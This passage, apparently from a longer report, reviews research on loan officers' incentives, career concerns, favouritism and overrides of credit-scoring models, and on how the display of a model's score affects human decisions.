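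In the simple model that accompanies the experiment, checking an application helps the officer only if it exposes a bad borrower. The officer's gain is then the pay for declining minus the pay for approving a loan that defaults. A penalty makes officers look harder because it raises this gain from 10 rupees under the baseline to 100. Under the volume bonus the gain is −20, so an officer who finds a bad borrower and declines the loan loses money.

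The officers behaved partly as the model predicts. In some sessions they had to pay 3 rupees to open each further section of a file, and officers who faced the penalty bought about one more section per application than those on the baseline. The model also predicts that officers on the volume bonus would stop reading and approve everyone, but they still turned down one application in six, and the drop in how much they read was too small to distinguish from chance. Cole and colleagues think that concern for reputation and career explains this. A bank that pays for volume may therefore avoid the harm for a while, because its officers are more careful than their pay encourages them to be.

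### Ratings that rise with the bonus

Before deciding, each officer rated the application from 0 to 100 on a form adapted from an Indian bank. The researchers told the officers that these ratings didn't affect their pay and that nobody would review them. Officers on the volume bonus still gave ratings 0.16 standard deviations higher than under the baseline. The two repayment bonuses raised ratings the most, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. These estimates adjust for differences between officers and between loans. Without that adjustment, average ratings were highest under the penalty scheme.

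Cole and colleagues can't tell why the ratings rose. The officers may have read less carefully and so found fewer problems. They may have wanted a respectable rating on file for a loan they meant to approve. Or they may have convinced themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were good.

A bank with a badly designed bonus may approve worse loans that look safer in its records. This is a particular danger when a bank turns officers' impressions into data for a model, as the bank in Harding and Vasconcelos's study did with its grades for management. The pay scheme would then affect the model too. Hard data only partly protect against this, since officers can also re-enter an applicant's figures until the result clears the cut-off.

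### Later pay and money at risk

After the 2008 financial crisis, many reformers wanted banks to pay bonuses later so that staff would care about how loans turned out. Cole and colleagues tested this by paying some officers 90 days after the session. The delay made the penalty scheme much less effective. When officers had to pay for information, those under the penalty scheme bought 1.2 more sections than baseline officers if they were paid immediately, but about 0.5 fewer if they had to wait.

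A bank has to delay the bonus somewhat, because it must wait to see which loans default. More than 90% of the defaults on loans like these came in the first five months, so 90 days would have been too short a wait. The bakery's loan might go bad in its third year, so the bank would have to hold back the bonus for much longer, and by then the officer might hardly count it as pay. Delay did seem to reduce the harm from the volume bonus, where the problem was the officer's eagerness.

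The researchers also tested limited liability. In an ordinary session under the penalty scheme, fines could wipe out an officer's earnings but couldn't push them below zero. Some officers instead began with 200 rupees that they could lose, just enough to cover the worst possible session. They seemed to read a little more and approve slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant, and their loans weren't clearly more profitable. This is weak support for clawbacks, although people may worry less about losing money an experimenter has just given them than about losing their own, and nobody in the laboratory could lose a job.

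### Bad news and the next officer

Officers' concern for their careers can distort lending even when no bonus is at stake. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied the small and medium business division of a multinational bank in Argentina. One officer looked after each firm, recommended how much to lend it, and rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. An officer who downgraded a firm after managing it for years was in effect admitting to managing it badly.

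The bank's policy recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years. As that limit approached, the officer could expect a successor to reassess the firm with no reason to defend its old rating. Hertzberg and colleagues compared officers' ratings over time with other banks' ratings of the same firms. During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

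Changes in the firms don't explain this. The bank also had a computer-generated rating for each firm, which used only verifiable facts and gave the officer no discretion, and it showed no such pattern in the third year. Officers' ratings improved even for firms that kept the same officer, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce the improvement.

Officers had good reason to hide problems. After downgrading a firm in the third year, an officer had 15% fewer firms to manage. If a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. Assuming a hidden problem does the officer no harm unless someone finds it, hiding it is the better choice when the chance of discovery is below one in two if exposure does twice the damage, or below one in four if it does four times the damage. Rotation works by raising that chance. It had no effect on the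 oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled.

Of the studies in this section, Hertzberg's comes closest to the situation of a loan officer working alongside a model, and it supports both sides of the argument about discretion. The officer's career concerns could not affect the computer's rating, which supports requiring officers to follow the model. But the officers had useful information, or could get it when they had to. When their ratings became more accurate, the bank relied on them more and also lent more.

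Rotation hands the bakery's account to an officer who has never met the baker, so it helps only if the gain in honesty outweighs the loss of the previous officer's knowledge of the baker. Lending improved at the bank in Argentina, but its rotation policy was already in place, so the study can't show how the bank would have done without it.

### When accountability improves ratings

If incentives can spoil an officer's judgement, better incentives should be able to improve it. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found evidence of this at a large state-owned Chinese bank. Before a reform in 2002 and 2003, groups of officers rated borrowers and no individual was accountable for the rating. Afterwards, one officer signed each rating and could be held liable if an inaccurate rating had helped to justify a loan that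 went bad. A committee under the branch president still had to approve each loan.

The bank rated borrowers from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). The table leaves out the two lowest ratings, which almost no borrowers received before the reform.

| Rating | Repaid in full and on time, before reform | Repaid in full and on time, after reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 73% |
| 4 | 53% | 80% |
| 5 | 49% | 86% |
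| 6 | 47% | 92% |
| 7 | 56% | 95% |
| 8 | 62% | 100% |

Before the reform, the ratings gave the bank almost no information, and borrowers rated 6 repaid less reliably than those rated 3. Firms that had defaulted in the past year even tended to get slightly better ratings than similar firms that hadn't. After the reform, repayment rose steadily from rating 3 to rating 8. The bank also began charging better-rated borrowers lower interest rates.

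The officers' careers also came to depend on their results. Among 299 officers, those with a 20 percentage point higher share of loans repaid were about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted.

China's economy was booming after the reform and borrowers' finances had improved, which could explain the general rise in repayment but not why the ratings began to separate good borrowers from bad ones. The bank's use of ratings also improved more in coastal provinces, where performance counted for more in promotions. But every branch went through the reform, so there was no comparison group. The reform also gave individual officers more authority along with more responsibility, and Stein's theory predicts that authority alone would make them work harder to learn about borrowers.

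After the reform, ratings predicted repayment better when the officer and the branch president had worked together for longer. This is compatible with the findings from Argentina, where the harm came from an officer's long attachment to a borrower. But a bank that rotates its staff between branches would break up both kinds of relationship.

Liability may have made the Chinese officers cautious as well as accurate. The share of loans with the top rating fell from 11% to 1.5%, even though borrowers' finances looked healthier than before. All 525 loans that still got the top rating were repaid on time, which suggests that officers reserved it for borrowers they had no doubts about.

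## Whether overrides based on relationships carry information or favour

A loan officer who approves a firm against the model's recommendation may know something good about the firm, or may be doing its owner a favour. Defenders of discretion expect such loans to default less often than the model predicted. Those who blame pay and career incentives suspect that officers are mostly helping friends or chasing targets, in which case the loans should default more often than predicted.

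In the earlier example of fifty overrides among firms with a PD of 8%, the model predicts four defaults. Only two of the firms would default if a well-informed officer had chosen them, but six could if the officer was badly informed.

If the officer approves old school friends as a favour, and they are no riskier than other owners with the same PD, about four will still default. More will default if the owners who ask for favours are the ones hiding problems. Favours can also cost the bank money without causing extra defaults. Suppose the officer cuts a friend's interest rate, so that the bank earns 3 instead of 5 on a repaid loan of 100. At a PD of 6%, an expected gain of 1.10 becomes an expected loss of 0.78.

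The right benchmark for the default rate on overrides is the probability of default (PD) that the model predicted for those loans. A bank that compares its overrides with its other loans will usually find that the overrides perform worse, because the model approved the others at lower PDs. The bank also needs about 300 overrides to have an 80% chance of telling a true default rate of 4% from a predicted 8% at the usual 5% significance level.

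### When the average shows nothing

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. Officers used discretion widely, especially for existing customers of medium credit quality.

This result does not clearly support either side. If the discretionary loans looked riskier on paper, the officers did well to choose ones that performed as well as the rest. Good and bad overrides may also have cancelled out. For example, 25 firms with a 4% default rate and 25 with a 12% rate would produce four defaults in total, the same number as 50 firms at the model's predicted rate of 8%.

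Steffen and colleagues also found that officers relied on soft information mainly for customers with no credit history, such as younger people, and mostly used hard information for the rest. Much of this discretion therefore consisted of reassessing recorded facts, which Liu's officers did much worse than a good model.

*Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting* (2011), by Cerqueiro, Degryse and Ongena, measures discretion as the variation in interest rates that the recorded facts about loans and borrowers can't explain. Discretion mattered most for small, unsecured loans and for small, opaque firms, where an officer's knowledge should be most useful. But it also mattered more for firms far from the lender, which officers presumably know less well, and in highly concentrated banking markets. This suggests that some officers charged more because the firm couldn't easily borrow elsewhere.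 Discretion played only a minor role in whether a firm got a loan.

In *Essays on banking*, a thesis with one chapter co-written with Degryse, Liberti and Ongena, Mosk (2014) found that a bank's private information about small firms helped explain its officers' discretionary decisions. Mosk also found that reorganising a bank changed officers' incentives to manipulate information. So officers act on what they know, but they also distort what they report. To find out which affects the bank's profit more, researchers have to separate overrides by the reasons for them.

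### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, using data from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made the lender's decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers from other institutions and gave them the final say, for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. It also wanted to reach a wider range of small firms, for which soft information probably matters more.

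The AI model uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or rejection and suggests a credit limit, interest rate and term, even for applicants it would reject. The lender then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who has an online meeting of about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague who took the application. The officer decides and must write down the reasons.

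These officers don't have the ten-year relationship that a banker might have with the bakery. They learn mostly from one conversation and from people who vouch for the applicant, and occasionally from a connection that the random assignment creates.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the model in every respect:

| Average terms | AI model | Officers |
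|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |

The AI model had recommended rejecting 61% of the borrowers in this sample, so most of the loans were low-side overrides. The lender told the researchers that officers rarely rejected anyone the model had approved.

### How to calculate a profit that nobody earned

For each loan, Chen and colleagues compared the lender's actual profit with what it would have earned on the AI model's terms. Profit is again the present value of repayments minus the amount lent. In the paper's example, the officer approved a limit of 200,000 yuan and the borrower used half of it:

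| | Officer's terms | AI model's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Interest rate | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Amount borrowed (yuan) | 100,000 | 50,000 (assumed) |
| Profit (yuan) | 5,933 | 3,491 (estimated) |
| Profit per 100 yuan lent | 5.93 | 6.98 |

The officer's contribution is the difference in profit, 2,442 yuan, divided by the 100,000 yuan actually lent, or 2.44%. The estimate for the AI model rests on three assumptions:

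1. A borrower with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much. In the lender's data, borrowing did rise almost in step with the limit.
2. The borrower would have repaid the same share of the loan on either set of terms.
3. If the AI model recommended rejection, the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate.

On this basis, the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan the AI model's decisions would have earned. As a share of the amount lent, the officers' contribution averaged 0.21 percentage points. It varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and was positive for 57% of loans.

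Most of the officers' advantage comes from lending more. Differences in loan size alone account for 37% of the variation in their contribution, and adding differences in interest rate and loan length raises this only to 42%. Once the researchers allowed for all three, whether the officer had overruled a rejection made no difference. In the example, the AI model's terms earn more per yuan lent. With only 100,000 yuan to lend, the lender would have done better to lend it all on those terms, for a profit of about 6,980 yuan.

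The second assumption makes it hardest to tell whether overrides carry information or favour. If an officer approves an applicant whom the AI model rejected, and the borrower doesn't repay, the calculation assigns the same proportional loss to the AI model, even though its rejection would have prevented the default. The study therefore can't show whether overridden loans default more or less often than the model predicted.

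Chen and colleagues say they could not study defaults because too few borrowers failed to repay their principal. The lender's debt collectors are effective, partly because they may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. But about 16% of the loans had a payment more than ten days late, which the lender counts as a default. Comparing these late payments with the AI model's risk forecasts would come closer to a direct test.

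The third assumption may instead make the officers look worse than they were. If the lender had followed the AI model and found no other borrowers, it would have earned nothing on the money for the 61% of loans the model marked for rejection.

### Which overrides earned more

How the officers' contribution varied from loan to loan matters more here than the average. The researchers used the officers' written reasons to identify soft information. Three assistants labelled 2,000 comments by topic, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business.

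The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was on loans with each feature, in percentage points of the amount lent. The last two columns split the year at 1 July, when the lender changed how it evaluated officers.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Whole of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
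| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower from same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application came from a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
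| Officer behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approved in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approved around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All twelve whole-year figures are statistically significant, but most are small. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, a comment on family support is associated with an extra 460 yuan of profit. The twelve features, together with the month, industry and officer, explain about 3% of the variation.

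Officers added more value when an existing client or an acquaintance had referred the borrower, and less when the officer and borrower came from the same province. One explanation is that a referral gives the officer information, since the person who makes it knows the borrower and has some reputation to lose. A shared home province creates goodwill but gives the officer little information about whether the borrower will repay.

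Chen and colleagues suggest that officers favoured borrowers from their hometowns by charging them less. One of their checks fits this. It assumed that borrowers would have borrowed the same amount unless the AI model's limit prevented it, which removes most of the effect of loan size, and the loss on hometown loans shrank only from 1.17 to 0.89 points. But the hometown effect disappeared in another check, which related the logarithm of actual profit to the logarithm of the AI model's estimated profit.

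A shared province is also a rough sign of a personal tie, because Chinese provinces have tens of millions of people. The regressions don't adjust for the borrower's province, so borrowers from the officers' home provinces may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with favour. Since the lender assigns officers at random, it could compare borrowers from the same province who got an officer from that province with those who didn't.

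The researchers attribute two other losses to incentives unrelated to friendship. Head-office loan officers are supposed to visit and check on the colleagues who take applications, but remote provinces are hard to reach, so misleading applications from there are more likely to get through. The lender also shows each officer's approvals on a large screen in real time. Officers who had fallen behind the usual pace added less value, which suggests that they approved loans to catch up.

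### Aversion or caution?

The biggest loss in the table is on borrowers who had loans from other institutions. Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of algorithm aversion. They argue that the AI model should be better at complicated cases, so officers who adjust its terms anyway must be overconfident. They also treat requests for documents that the AI model had already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion. One officer with more than ten years in the job told them, "we have better judgement than the model".

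Neither feature measures distrust directly. An officer may lend less to a borrower with other debts out of ordinary caution, and the profit calculation would penalise that because it assumes a larger loan would have been repaid just as well. Lending less on a profitable loan therefore always looks like a mistake. When the researchers removed most of the effect of loan size, the loss on these borrowers fell from 1.44 to 0.57 points, so more than half of the supposed aversion may reflect differences in how much to lend.

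The evidence of fatigue is weaker still. Losses in the busiest hours and around holidays were small, and both disappeared in the same check.

### What changed when loan quality counted

Before July 2024, officers received a salary and a bonus, and the lender had no formal rule for judging the quality of their loans. From 1 July, the lender gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and to the default rate on the officer's approvals over the previous 12 months.

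Soft information then seemed to become more valuable. The gain linked to comments on family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the gain linked to business prospects rose from almost nothing to 0.47, although the second increase is significant only at the 10% level. The loss on hometown loans fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The loss on applications from remote areas also fell.

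The hometown result is the study's best evidence that officers were doing favours. An officer who sincerely overestimated people from home would probably keep doing so under a new evaluation rule, at least until the defaults came in, whereas one who knew a loan was a favour could stop as soon as the rule penalised favours.

Pressure to keep up with colleagues did more harm after the change, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half of the evaluation. The losses that the researchers attribute to algorithm aversion also grew, and a loss appeared in the busiest hours, where there had been none before. The researchers suggest that officers relied less on the AI model once they had to answer for the results, and that the extra care tired them out.

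Caution could also explain some of this. An officer evaluated on defaults has good reason to lend less to people who already owe money elsewhere. The policy may have produced the prudence it was meant to, which would still count as a loss in the profit calculation.

The lender applied the new rule to everyone on the same day, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the loan officers' department from the department that brings in applications. The two had shared an executive whose main interest was volume, so this change might account for some of the improvement. The study also leaves out loans with money still outstanding, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year than from the first.

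### Mistakes made in good faith

Some overrides go wrong even though the officer has real information and isn't trying to do anyone a favour. *Making sense of soft information* examines such mistakes at a US credit union, a lender owned by its members. The credit union's guidelines recommended rejecting applicants with a credit score below 620 or debts above 45% of income, but officers could override the guidelines if they recorded why. About 80% of the loans in the study departed from the guidelines in some way.

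Employees also wrote notes on their routine dealings with members. The researchers measured soft information as the share of all words in the notes taken up by words about a borrower's family, work, education and social life, and by phrases such as "I think". The data cover 49,680 loans from 2005 to 2008.

On average, soft information helped. When the measure of soft information was one standard deviation higher, the charge-off rate was 0.26 percentage points lower, compared with an average rate of 2.2%. (A lender charges off a loan when it gives up on collecting it.) When the borrower's credit score was one standard deviation higher, the rate was about 0.38 points lower.

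For some officers, more soft information went with worse loans. For officers who had worked in sales, a one-standard-deviation increase in soft information raised charge-offs by about 0.7 points. The researchers attribute this to salespeople learning to look for reasons to close a deal. When a male officer lent to a male borrower, the same increase raised charge-offs by about 0.8 points. One officer began a note on a would-be motorcycle buyer with "I met J. today...what a guy!" and mentioned several slaps on the back. Loans by women to women showed no such pattern.

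Experience at the credit union reduced the mistakes that officers made when they were busy or a weekend was near, but it did not reduce mistakes by officers with a sales background or by men lending to men. The harm was smaller when the approving officer had written most of the notes, so some of it may come from having to interpret a colleague's impressions.

The same results could arise if borrowers chose officers they got on with. The researchers therefore looked at loans made through a call centre, where members reached an officer at random. Several results also appeared in these loans, although the samples were small and the researchers couldn't test the effect of a sales background.

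*Making sense of soft information* presents these overrides as honest misjudgement rather than favour. One piece of evidence is that officers didn't charge more for the loans they misjudged, which suggests they didn't notice the extra risk. But an officer doing a favour wouldn't charge more either. The credit union paid bonuses for building relationships and explaining decisions well, and didn't penalise officers for bad loans. A warm, detailed note could therefore reflect what the officer knew, or justify a loan the officer already wanted to make.

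The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The new evaluation rule at the Chinese lender seems to have reduced the loss from hometown ties within months. If male officers trust other men without realising it, a similar rule might not help much. When an applicant and the first officer get on well, the credit union could instead have a second officer decide on the loan.

### A test that could settle it

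None of these studies has data on how rejected applicants would have repaid, which is the selective labels problem again. Privacy law prevented the Chinese lender from keeping these applicants' files. The slider experiment can still show whether more discretion helped.

A bank could run a better test on applicants near the cut-off, such as the firms with a PD of 8%:

1. An officer meets each applicant and records a verdict, the reasons for it, and any connection with the owner.
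2. The bank then divides the applicants at random into two halves. In one half, the officer's verdict decides. In the other half, everyone gets a loan on standard terms.
3. The bank compares defaults in the second half between the firms the officer wanted to approve and those the officer wanted to reject.

Officers don't know in advance which half an applicant will be in, so they still have a reason to learn about each applicant. Because everyone in the second half gets a loan, the bank sees what happens to the firms officers would have turned down.

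To tell whether overrides reflect information or favour, the bank would also need an officer who doesn't know the owner to judge each firm. The table shows the expected results if half of the firms have a default rate of 4% and the other half 12%.

| Who gives the verdict | Firms the officer wants to approve | Default rate among those firms | Default rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with no information | 50% | 8% | 8% |
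| Acquaintance with information | 50% | 4% | 12% |
| Acquaintance doing favours | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Acquaintance doing both | 70% | 6.3% | 12% |

Favour increases approvals, while information widens the gap between the two default rates. In the last row, the officer recognises all the safe firms but also approves 20 risky ones out of friendship. With the usual payoffs, the bank gains an expected 64 per 100 applicants, about half of the 120 it would gain without the favours. That is still better than following the cut-off, which rejects all 100 firms and earns nothing, so a bank can lose money by banning overrides even when it has clear evidence of favouritism.

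The test is cheap because the bank roughly breaks even on loans near the cut-off. Detecting a difference between default rates of 4% and 12% takes about 360 loans in the half where everyone is approved. If each loan is $25,000 and the PD is 8%, the bank would expect to lose $50 per loan, or $18,000 in all, although luck could easily move the result by $80,000 in either direction. Detecting a difference between 6% and 10% would take about four times as many loans. The test also harms borrowers who get loans against the officer's advice and can't repay them.

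A lender that assigns applications to officers at random can estimate the default rate on a lenient officer's extra approvals without running an experiment. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar applicants. The stricter one approves 400, of whom 20 default, and the more lenient one approves 500, of whom 32 default. If the lenient officer approved the same kinds of applicant as the strict one plus 100 more, then 12 of those extra 100 defaulted, well above the break-even rate of 7.7%. The only record of rejected applicants this requires is a count for each officer, which identifies nobody.

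But this comparison fails if the lenient officer is also a better or worse judge of borrowers, because the two officers' first 400 approvals would then differ as well. The lender also cannot learn anything about motive from the comparison without recording which officers knew which applicants.

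## Whether a different display of the output improves decisions

Changing what loan officers see on their screens is cheaper than changing their pay or taking decisions away from them. A clearer display should help officers who misunderstand the model's output. But officers may understand the output and still give it too little weight, and then showing them more detail may not help.

### Five versions of the same screen

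Dreyfuss and Hoong tested several displays on 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, recruited in October and November 2024. Participants had an average of 12 years' experience, and each judged 60 real applications to Home Credit, a multinational consumer lender. The form showed the size of the loan and its instalments, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three outside credit scores. Participants estimated the chance that the applicant would pay on time, then approved or denied the loan. They earned ten cents for each correct decision.

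After ten practice decisions, participants made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order, which gave 7,450 decisions in all. They saw the application in every condition. In four, they also saw some output from a model trained on Home Credit's records that scored each applicant's chance of repaying from 0 to 100.

| What participants saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
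|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The model's score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above or below 70 | 66.6% |

About 66% of the applicants paid on time, so approving everyone would have been right that often. The specialists did barely better when they worked alone. Approving only the applicants whom the model scored above 50 would have been right 82% of the time. Participants who saw the score were right only 70% of the time, and their small gain over working alone could have been due to chance.

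Participants were most accurate with the message about 50, although it contained less information than the full score. Their accuracy was four percentage points higher than with the full score (95% confidence interval about one to seven points), or 2.9 points higher after adjusting for differences between the applications. They also decided about 7% faster. This display closed only a third of the gap between their accuracy with the full score and the accuracy the model would have achieved alone.

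Ignorance about the model can't easily explain the gap. The instructions included the model's accuracy, the participants' own results from the practice round, and the fact that the model had every detail on the form. Participants could reread this information at any time.

### Counting the same facts twice

The specialists relied too much on their own reading of the application. Their own estimates added no information about who would repay beyond the model's score, so the best policy was to ignore those estimates. Instead, their decisions to approve applicants with the same score depended heavily on their first impressions.

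One error that produces this pattern is double counting. Suppose that half of all applicants repay. An officer reads a file and puts the applicant's chance at 30%, while the model puts it at 70%. As odds of repayment, these are 3 to 7 and 7 to 3. If the two assessments rested on separate evidence, the officer could combine them by multiplying the odds:

(3/7) × (7/3) = 1

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance, which would be a reasonable estimate if the model had used the accounts and the officer had visited the business. But if both used the same form, the model's estimate already reflects the low income and short job history that worried the officer. The right answer is then 70%, and an officer who settles on 50% has counted the same facts against the applicant twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

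Another error is automation neglect, which means giving the model's signal less weight than its accuracy warrants. Economists often represent it with a power α below 1:

combined odds = officer's odds × (model's odds)^α

With α = 1, the officer double counts but otherwise takes the model at face value. With α = ½, the estimate in the example falls from 50% to about 40%. If the officer knows nothing extra, the formula shouldn't include the officer's own odds.

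These errors suggest different remedies. Listing the facts the model used might reduce double counting, while an officer who doubts the model may need to see its track record. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested participants separately for several biases. Those who showed more automation neglect gained more from the model's help, but those who showed more correlation neglect did not. This is only weak evidence for automation neglect, because it compares subgroups of 149 people and a bias in an abstract puzzle may not predict behaviour on a loan file.

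### Why less information helped

Showing a loan officer a broad range instead of the exact score can improve decisions because it makes a mildly favourable score look more favourable. If the model's scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100, scores above 50 average 75, so an officer who sees only "above 50" should treat the applicant as having a 75% chance of repaying.

The table shows an officer who double counts and approves anyone with a combined estimate above 50%. The model gives the first applicant a 60% chance of repaying and the second a 40% chance, so the officer should approve the first and reject the second.

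| What the screen shows | Officer's own estimate 30%, model's score 60 | Officer's own estimate 70%, model's score 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 39%: reject | 61%: approve |
| Above or below 50 | 56%: approve | 44%: reject |
| Above or below 30 | 44%: reject | 81%: approve |
| Above or below 70 | 19%: reject | 56%: approve |

Only the message about 50 leads to the right decision on both applicants. The officer still double counts, but the message is strong enough to outweigh the error. The other two messages fail because they don't separate applicants at the score where the decision should change. Both applicants score above 30 and below 70. Even an officer who followed the messages exactly would approve people with scores in the 30s and 40s when told "above 30", and reject people with scores in the 50s and 60s when told "below 70".

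The specialists approved more of the applicants marked "above" when the threshold was higher, and rejected more of those marked "below" when it was lower. So they understood what the messages at 30 and 70 meant, but the messages left out the information they needed.

Hiding the score can also make decisions worse. Suppose the model gives an applicant a score of 90 and the officer's own estimate is 20%. An officer who sees the 90 reaches a combined estimate of 69% and rightly approves, while one who sees only "above 50" reaches 43% and wrongly rejects. Whether the simpler message helps overall therefore depends on how often it improves a decision and how often it makes one worse. In the experiment, specialists tended to follow the message when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and to overrule it when their view was stronger. Most of the improvement came from approving good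 applicants whom they would otherwise have turned down.

### Wrong estimates or the wrong cut-off?

An officer with an accurate estimate can still make a bad decision by applying the wrong cut-off, for instance by demanding an 80% chance of repayment when 50% is enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong could check for this because participants had stated their estimates. Most participants switched from denying to approving at about 50%, which was the right cut-off, so their mistakes came mainly from their estimates. This evidence is weaker because participants gave their estimates and decisions on the same page, which may have encouraged them to keep the two consistent.

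Some experiments can't separate the two kinds of mistake. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, people playing loan officers rated how likely they were to approve each loan on a five-point scale. A rating of 5 won or lost ten cents, a 4 won or lost five, and a 3 had no effect on pay. Someone who believes the borrower has a 60% chance of repaying expects to earn two cents from a 5 and one cent from a 4, so a participant who wants the highest average pay should never choose 4. A participant who chooses 4 anyway may be unsure about the borrower or just cautious.

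A bank's cut-off is also much less intuitive than 50%. With the payoffs used for the bakery, it is 92.3%, so the officer should reject a firm that has a 90% chance of repaying. Specialists who found the right cut-off when it was 50% might not find this one.

In theory, the best threshold for a two-way message is roughly the point at which someone relying on the model alone would change the decision. For the bakery's bank, that point is the cut-off, a PD of 7.7%. Lenders whose software labels applications "recommended approval" or "recommended decline" therefore already use the kind of display that did best in the experiment. Lenders that use Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems do too, because those systems sort mortgage applications into a few categories such as "approve" and "refer". For these lenders, the experiment is mainly a reason not to replace the label with a raw score.

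The label's usefulness depends on its cut-off. If a thinner margin lowers the break-even PD to 4.8%, a label still based on the old 7.7% groups good and bad loans together, much as the thresholds of 30 and 70 did.

Officers may also choose poorly if the bank lets them pick their own display. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered a choice at the end, 69 participants chose the full score, 45 a two-way message and 35 no help. Half of those who had done best with a two-way message chose the full score. Many of those who set their own threshold put it above 50, although participants had done no better with a threshold of 70 than working alone.

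### When the officer knows something extra

The specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the model lacked. An officer who does have such information may need to see the PD itself. Suppose the bakery's signed contract with the hospital halves its odds of default. If the model's PD was 8%, the contract lowers it to about 4%, and the bank should lend. If the model's PD was 40%, the contract lowers it only to 25%, and the bank should still refuse. An officer who sees only "recommended decline" can't tell which case applies.

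The simpler message therefore suits officers who know nothing beyond what the model uses, but it hampers the well-informed officers whom defenders of discretion have in mind. It is also of little use for setting an interest rate or loan size, which the experiment did not test. The bank could let software set these terms, or show the probability of default only to officers who first record what they know.

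The stakes were small too. Four more correct decisions in every hundred earned a specialist an extra 40 cents, and bonuses came to about $3 to $4 on top of a fee of $16 to $40. No specialist could lose a job or face a regulator's questions over a default. At a bank, an approve-or-decline recommendation also makes it obvious when an officer overrules the model, whereas an officer who sees only a PD of 8% can call an approval a close case. Fear of blame might then make officers follow the recommendation even when they know better.

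The display helped some people much more than others. Specialists who thought they had little information beyond what the model used gained 7.4 points from the message about 50, compared with working alone, while those who thought they had more gained 4.2. Men gained 9.5 points and women 2.6, although they were about equally accurate without the model. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from a statistical model of the specialists' behaviour that choosing the best threshold for each person would add another 2.5 points, but they had only ten decisions per person under each condition.

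A bank could use a design from college admissions to measure how much weight its officers give a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US college. The experiment used two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed about the same applicant, and randomly selected which model's score the admissions staff saw. If two such models gave the bakery PDs of 6% and 9%, the bank could show either without using a model it knew to be worse. Over many applications, it would learn how much a difference of three percentage points affects its officers' decisions.

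### Fact-checkers who did best with the full score

The advantage of a two-way message did not appear in a different task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to judge, with help from an AI, whether statements were true or false. When people made every decision, they did best if they saw the AI's full probability, though a three-level signal (roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true") worked about as well.

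These participants also gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had agreed with it. But unlike the loan specialists, they often knew something useful themselves. That may be why the full probability helped them, as it would help the officer who knows about the hospital contract. The tasks and participants also differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

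The fact-checkers erred mostly by being overconfident in their own judgement. They gave the AI's prediction about the right weight but gave their own opinion too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, suggested instead that radiologists had too little confidence in the AI. If loan officers resemble the fact-checkers, evidence of the model's accuracy won't help much, and the bank would do better to show officers how their own past estimates turned out.

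In the fact-checking study, the display mattered much less than who decided which cases. The best policy was to let the AI decide where it was confident and give people the rest. Under that policy, showing people the AI's prediction improved accuracy by almost nothing. The researchers also estimated that if they replaced GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they had used, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, people working with the new model would do only negligibly better than the model alone.

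### Showing the model's reasons

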